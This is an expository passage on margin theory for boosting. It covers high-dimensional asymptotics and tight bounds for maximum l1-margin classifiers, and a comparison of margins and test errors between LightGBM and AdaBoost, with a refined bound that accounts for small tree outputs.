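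*A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ₁-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020) studies problems in which each base classifier is a numerical feature of the object. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and there are enough features to fit every training label. The "ℓ₁" means that the margin is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, as in boosting. Under a class of statistical models, a system of nonlinear equations determines the maximum margin and the exact test error in the limit. The theory also relates this error to the Bayes error and gives the proportion of features that receive nonzero weight.

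These calculations avoid the looseness of the bounds, but they depend on the assumed model. In that model, the features are fixed in advance and may be correlated only through a limited number of common factors. Trees that AdaBoost grows to suit the current example weights do not satisfy these assumptions.

*Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (2022) asks how fast the error falls when the labels contain no noise and follow a linear rule w\*, scaled to have Euclidean length 1. Earlier work had shown that the error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most of order

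(‖w\*‖₁²/n)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors, where ‖w\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in w\*. One might hope for a faster rate when w\* is sparse, meaning that only a few features matter. The 2022 paper proves a matching lower bound, so sparsity improves the rate by logarithmic factors at most. Other methods designed for sparse rules reach an error of order s ln(d)/n, where s is the number of relevant features and d the total number.

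With a million examples, a million features (ten of them relevant and equally weighted) and all constants set to 1, the first expression is about 0.02 and the second is about 0.00014. The maximum-margin classifier needs eight times as much data to halve its error, while the better methods need about twice as much.

The paper attributes the slow rate to maximising the margin. The true rule makes no mistakes, but some training examples lie very close to its boundary, so its minimum margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Other rules achieve a minimum margin of order 1/(n‖w\*‖₁)^(1/3) or more. In the example above, the true rule's margin is about 0.001 or less, and the maximum is about 0.007. A method that maximises the margin therefore returns a wrong rule instead of the true one. In the experiment by Rudin and colleagues, the vote that never errs also did not have the largest minimum margin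 on the data with 51 relevant coordinates.

In these settings, reaching the maximum margin is not a good goal in itself, even with clean labels and plenty of data. This does not show that AdaBoost benefits from falling short of the maximum. The slow rate applies to the exact maximum-margin classifier, which is compared with methods that exploit sparsity, not with AdaBoost's own limit.

### Small margins in gradient boosting

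In practice, gradient boosting can have smaller margins than AdaBoost and still make fewer errors. On the forest data discussed earlier, LightGBM predicted slightly better than AdaBoost despite much smaller margins. Grønlund and colleagues found the same pattern on three more datasets, with 200 rounds and trees of equal size. In the table, AdaBoost's number comes first in each pair.

| Dataset | Test error | Mean margin | 1/θ² at the mean margin | Refined factor at the mean margin |
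|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 3.3%, 2.9% | 0.170, 0.028 | 35, 1,276 | 34, 36 |
| Boone | 5.9%, 5.5% | 0.311, 0.082 | 10, 149 | 9, 12 |
| Higgs | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.075, 0.018 | 179, 3,086 | 177, 89 |
| Diabetes | 26.8%, 26.0% | 0.148, 0.142 | 46, 50 | 44, 11 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. In the standard bounds, the complexity term grows with 1/θ², which on the forest data is 37 times larger for LightGBM than for AdaBoost. Differences in tree depth, which Reyzin and Schapire used to defend the margin explanation against arc-gv, do not explain these results, because LightGBM's trees were on average slightly deeper than AdaBoost's on the three large datasets and equally deep on the fourth. With stumps, which all have the same shape, LightGBM still had the lower test error on all four datasets and the smaller mean margin on three.

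Much of the difference comes from how margins are normalised. Suppose the first tree outputs 1 for an example with label +1, and every later tree has the same weight but outputs 0 for it. The prediction never changes, but the margin θ after t rounds is 1/t, so 1/θ² rises from 1 to 40,000 after 200 rounds. LightGBM's trees behave much like this because most of their outputs are near zero.

The refined bound of Grønlund and colleagues corrects for this by measuring how far the individual trees' outputs lie from the vote f(x). In the polling argument behind the first margin bound, a small poll is enough when nearly all voters give the same answer. If every base classifier outputs +1 or −1, the average squared distance from f(x) is 1 − f(x)², which is close to 1 when margins are small. The measured values, which give more weight to examples with large distances, were between 0.92 and 0.99 for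 AdaBoost and between 0.03 and 0.21 for LightGBM. The refined factor is roughly this value divided by θ², but never less than 1/θ. As the table shows, it removes nearly all of LightGBM's apparent disadvantage on the forest and Boone data, and it favours LightGBM on the other two datasets.

Grønlund and colleagues developed the new bound after seeing these results, and they do not regard the agreement as final proof that small outputs explain gradient boosting's success. Corinna Cortes and colleagues had derived another bound, which depends on the size of the predictions in a tree's leaves but not on how many training examples reach each leaf. This omission matters on the forest data because very few examples reach a leaf with a large prediction.
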